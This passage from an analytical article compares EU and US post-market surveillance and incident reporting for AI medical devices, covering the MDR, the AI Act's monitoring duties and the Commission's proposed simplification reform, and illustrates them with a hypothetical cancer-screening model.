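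The MDR does not provide for American-style predetermined change control plans. Notified bodies also have a continuing role that the FDA lacks for most AI devices. They normally audit a manufacturer at least once a year, make unannounced visits and issue certificates that last no more than five years. These certificates resemble the expiring authorizations that some American researchers have proposed. But an audit mainly checks whether the company follows its procedures. An auditor can see that the maker of the screening model never measured the model's sensitivity in use, but is unlikely to discover that the sensitivity has fallen.

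### What does the AI Act add?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to AI in many industries. It classes medical AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device has to be assessed by a notified body. Most diagnostic AI meets both conditions.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from the organizations using the system. Where relevant, the provider must also analyze how the system interacts with other AI systems, which the MDR does not explicitly mention. Without this analysis, a hospital that uses one model to select urgent scans and another to read them could have a fault that neither provider sees. A device maker can build the AI Act's requirements into its existing surveillance plan instead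 of running a second monitoring system, as long as the protection is equivalent.

Article 73 of the AI Act generally gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, the Act narrows this duty to breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, since the MDR already covers harm to health. A manufacturer would therefore report a missed cancer only under the MDR. But a model that worked much worse for one ethnic group, like the retina model whose sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79%, might breach laws against discrimination. The manufacturer might then have to report it under the AI Act, even if the model's average accuracy matched the label.

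The Act would probably change more for hospitals than for manufacturers. Under Article 26, organizations that use a high-risk system must monitor it according to its instructions, inform the provider of relevant findings and stop using it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. They must also keep its logs for a period suited to its purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months is far too short for a screening tool, because the logs could be gone before the first missed cancers came to light, so the instructions should require hospitals to keep them for several years.

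None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. Under the original Act, they were to start on August 2, 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In June 2026, the Parliament gave final approval to amendments that postpone part of the Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The new date for AI in medical devices is August 2, 2028. The amendments also removed overlapping rules for machinery but left medical devices under the Act, and the device industry now wants similar relief.

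### Duty by duty

| Duty | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for problems | Active surveillance plan for every device | Quality system for every device; FDA can order a study of some |
| Periodic safety reports | Classes IIa, IIb and III | Devices with premarket approval, which few AI devices have |
| Manufacturer reports a death | 10 days | 30 days |
| Manufacturer reports other serious harm | 10 or 15 days | 30 days |
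| Manufacturer reports an urgent public danger | 2 days | 5 work days |
| Rise in lesser incidents | Trend report | No separate duty |
| Hospital reports serious harm | Depends on the country | 10 work days |
| Manufacturer reports a safety correction | Before starting, unless urgent | Within 10 working days of starting |
| What the public can read | Safety notices | Individual reports and recalls |
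| Planned software changes | No specific route in the MDR | Predetermined change control plan |

On paper, the European rules are better suited to faults that nobody notices. A manufacturer that has received no complaints usually has nothing more to do under the American rules, but under the European ones it must still show how it looked for faults. Europe's shorter deadline, 15 days instead of 30, matters less. In the screening fleet, the extra 15 days amount to about 20 missed cancers, compared with 500 during the year spent waiting for diagnoses.

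Outsiders can check the American system more easily. Researchers have found blank fields, late reports and misclassified deaths in MAUDE because the database is public. Only the authorities and companies can read European incident reports, so it is hard to tell how well Europe's stronger duties work. Some companies sell in both markets, and a company that measures its model's accuracy for a European safety report could also give the results to American hospitals.

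### What would the proposed reform change?

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the device rules. Its evaluation had found that they led to unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), in *Medical devices*. The main changes for AI surveillance are in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025):

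| | Current rules | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports, classes IIb and III | Every year | In the first year, then every two years |
| Safety reports, class IIa | At least every two years | When necessary |
| Less urgent serious incidents | 15 days | 30 days |
| Trend reports | Increase could affect the benefit-risk balance and create an unacceptable risk | Increase could affect the benefit-risk balance |
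| Preventive or corrective action after surveillance | Manufacturer informs authorities | Authorities may ask to be informed of actions that reduce a risk |
| Certificates | Valid for up to five years | No fixed expiry, with periodic reviews |
| Routine audits | At least every year | Every two years if there are no safety issues |
| Software changes | Approval for changes that could affect safety or performance | Three levels of control, and agreed change plans where appropriate |
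| AI Act | Most duties from August 2028 | Most duties no longer apply directly |

The longer interval between safety reports would matter more than the longer deadline for reporting incidents. If the manufacturer of the screening model analyzed its data only for these reports, the average delay in finding the fault would rise from 18 months to two years, and the fleet would miss another 250 cancers. The manufacturer would have to report sooner if the balance of benefits and risks changed significantly, but it can't detect such a change without analyzing the data. The proposal would also put some software in lower risk classes. A product that moved from class IIb to IIa would go from annual reports to reports "when necessary".

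*Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), from BEUC, the European association of consumer organizations, asks for more frequent safety reports than the Commission proposed. A single reporting interval for a whole risk class may be the wrong approach, whatever its length. It would be better to keep annual reports for screening tools and other products whose errors surface slowly.

Team-NB also proposes an alternative that would base oversight on a manufacturer's past performance. Devices would get more attention early in their life, when Team-NB says most issues arise, and would later be checked to see whether they still meet the state of the art. American recall figures support the early attention, since 43% of recall events for AI devices came within a year of authorization. But a clean record is weak evidence that a screening model works well if the company never measures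 the model's sensitivity.

Dropping the "unacceptable risk" condition from Article 88 would, by contrast, make more trends reportable. A company could no longer leave a significant increase unreported by arguing that the risk was still acceptable. The Commission's summary of its proposal doesn't mention this change, so it is unclear how much the Commission meant it to achieve. Missed cancers would still fall under Article 87.

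At present, a manufacturer must inform the authorities when its surveillance shows that preventive or corrective action is needed, even if no serious incident has occurred. Under the proposal, it would have to do so only if they asked. Field safety corrective actions would still have to be reported. But if the maker of the screening model noticed a small decline in performance and fixed it in the next update, the authorities might not know to ask, and no one would consider whether to reread old exams.

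The proposal would divide software updates into those a manufacturer can make without first telling the notified body, those it must announce but can make without approval, and those that need approval. The manufacturer and the notified body could also agree on a predetermined change control plan, which would have the same benefits and risks as an American one. Since the proposal would also reduce audits and safety reports, it would be sensible for the plan to require monitoring after each significant update.

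### Should medical devices leave the AI Act?

The Commission also wants to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act would then no longer apply directly to these devices, including the monitoring duties in Article 72, the incident reports in Article 73 and the duties of hospitals. The Commission could then write AI requirements into the device rules instead.

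Industry argues that two laws covering the same product duplicate work without making it safer. The Commission agrees that parallel rules could overlap and "stifle innovation". DNV, a notified body, told Medical Device Network that closer alignment was a "real opportunity" to simplify assessments when notified bodies' capacity is already stretched. For serious harm to patients, the overlap is smaller than it sounds, because Article 73 already leaves most medical incidents to the MDR and Article 72 allows a combined plan.

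The TÜV association, which represents German testing and certification organizations, objects to what it calls a "sector exit" from the AI Act. Its September statement, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), warned that this could happen alongside the wider device reform. Some of the association's members earn money from assessing devices, so they have an interest in keeping requirements that call for more assessment. The objection still has force, because the proposal would remove the existing duties without replacing them with equivalent ones. The proposal would let the Commission add AI requirements "where needed", taking into account the part of the Act that covers matters such as data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The duties to monitor and report, and the duties of hospitals, are in other parts of the Act.

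Even MedTech Europe, the device makers' association, has warned that the draft does not yet provide the legal clarity companies need, according to Trevino. A reasonable compromise would be to move all the requirements into device law, but write the monitoring duties into the regulation itself before the AI Act stops applying. This is especially important for hospitals' duty to monitor, because the MDR has nothing similar and manufacturers can't measure accuracy without hospitals' diagnoses.

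### The case for simplification, and where the reform stands

The Commission's strongest argument is that excessive rules can also harm patients. About 90% of Europe's device companies are small or medium-sized, and some may withdraw products or delay new ones because of the cost of complying. In the earlier example, radiologists find 80% of cancers alone and 90% with the working model. If the model's maker left the European market, the 100 hospitals would miss 500 more cancers a year, the same increase that the fault causes. The Commission estimates that the whole reform would save more than €3 billion a year. Health Commissioner Olivér Várhelyi promised members of the Parliament that there would be "no compromise on safety", according to EU Reporter's *Let me be very clear, there will be no compromise on safety*.

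There is less evidence for that promise than there is about costs. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the changes targeted and urgent. Of the 427 responses to its call for evidence, 260 came from companies and business associations and one from a consumer organization. Companies know what a safety report costs them, but neither they nor the Commission can easily tell how many faults an annual report catches sooner than a report every two years would. Trevino similarly argues that the changes for laboratory tests remove outside checks but keep the underlying obligations, so a weakness may surface later, when it costs more to fix.

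The reform is not yet law. On July 1, 2026, the Parliament's lead negotiator published a draft report proposing more than 130 amendments, many of which the German industry group Pharma Deutschland welcomed in *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026). The Parliament's public health committee has since adopted a position that keeps most of the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Parliament therefore seems likely to keep the reform's broad direction of fewer routine reports and more freedom to change products.

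The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council, which represents the national governments, must also agree to the same text before the rules can change. It was still discussing the proposal in June, when it issued a progress report titled *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). If the two institutions have not finished by August 2028, the AI Act's duties will start to apply to medical devices, and companies may have to prepare for rules that the EU then removes.
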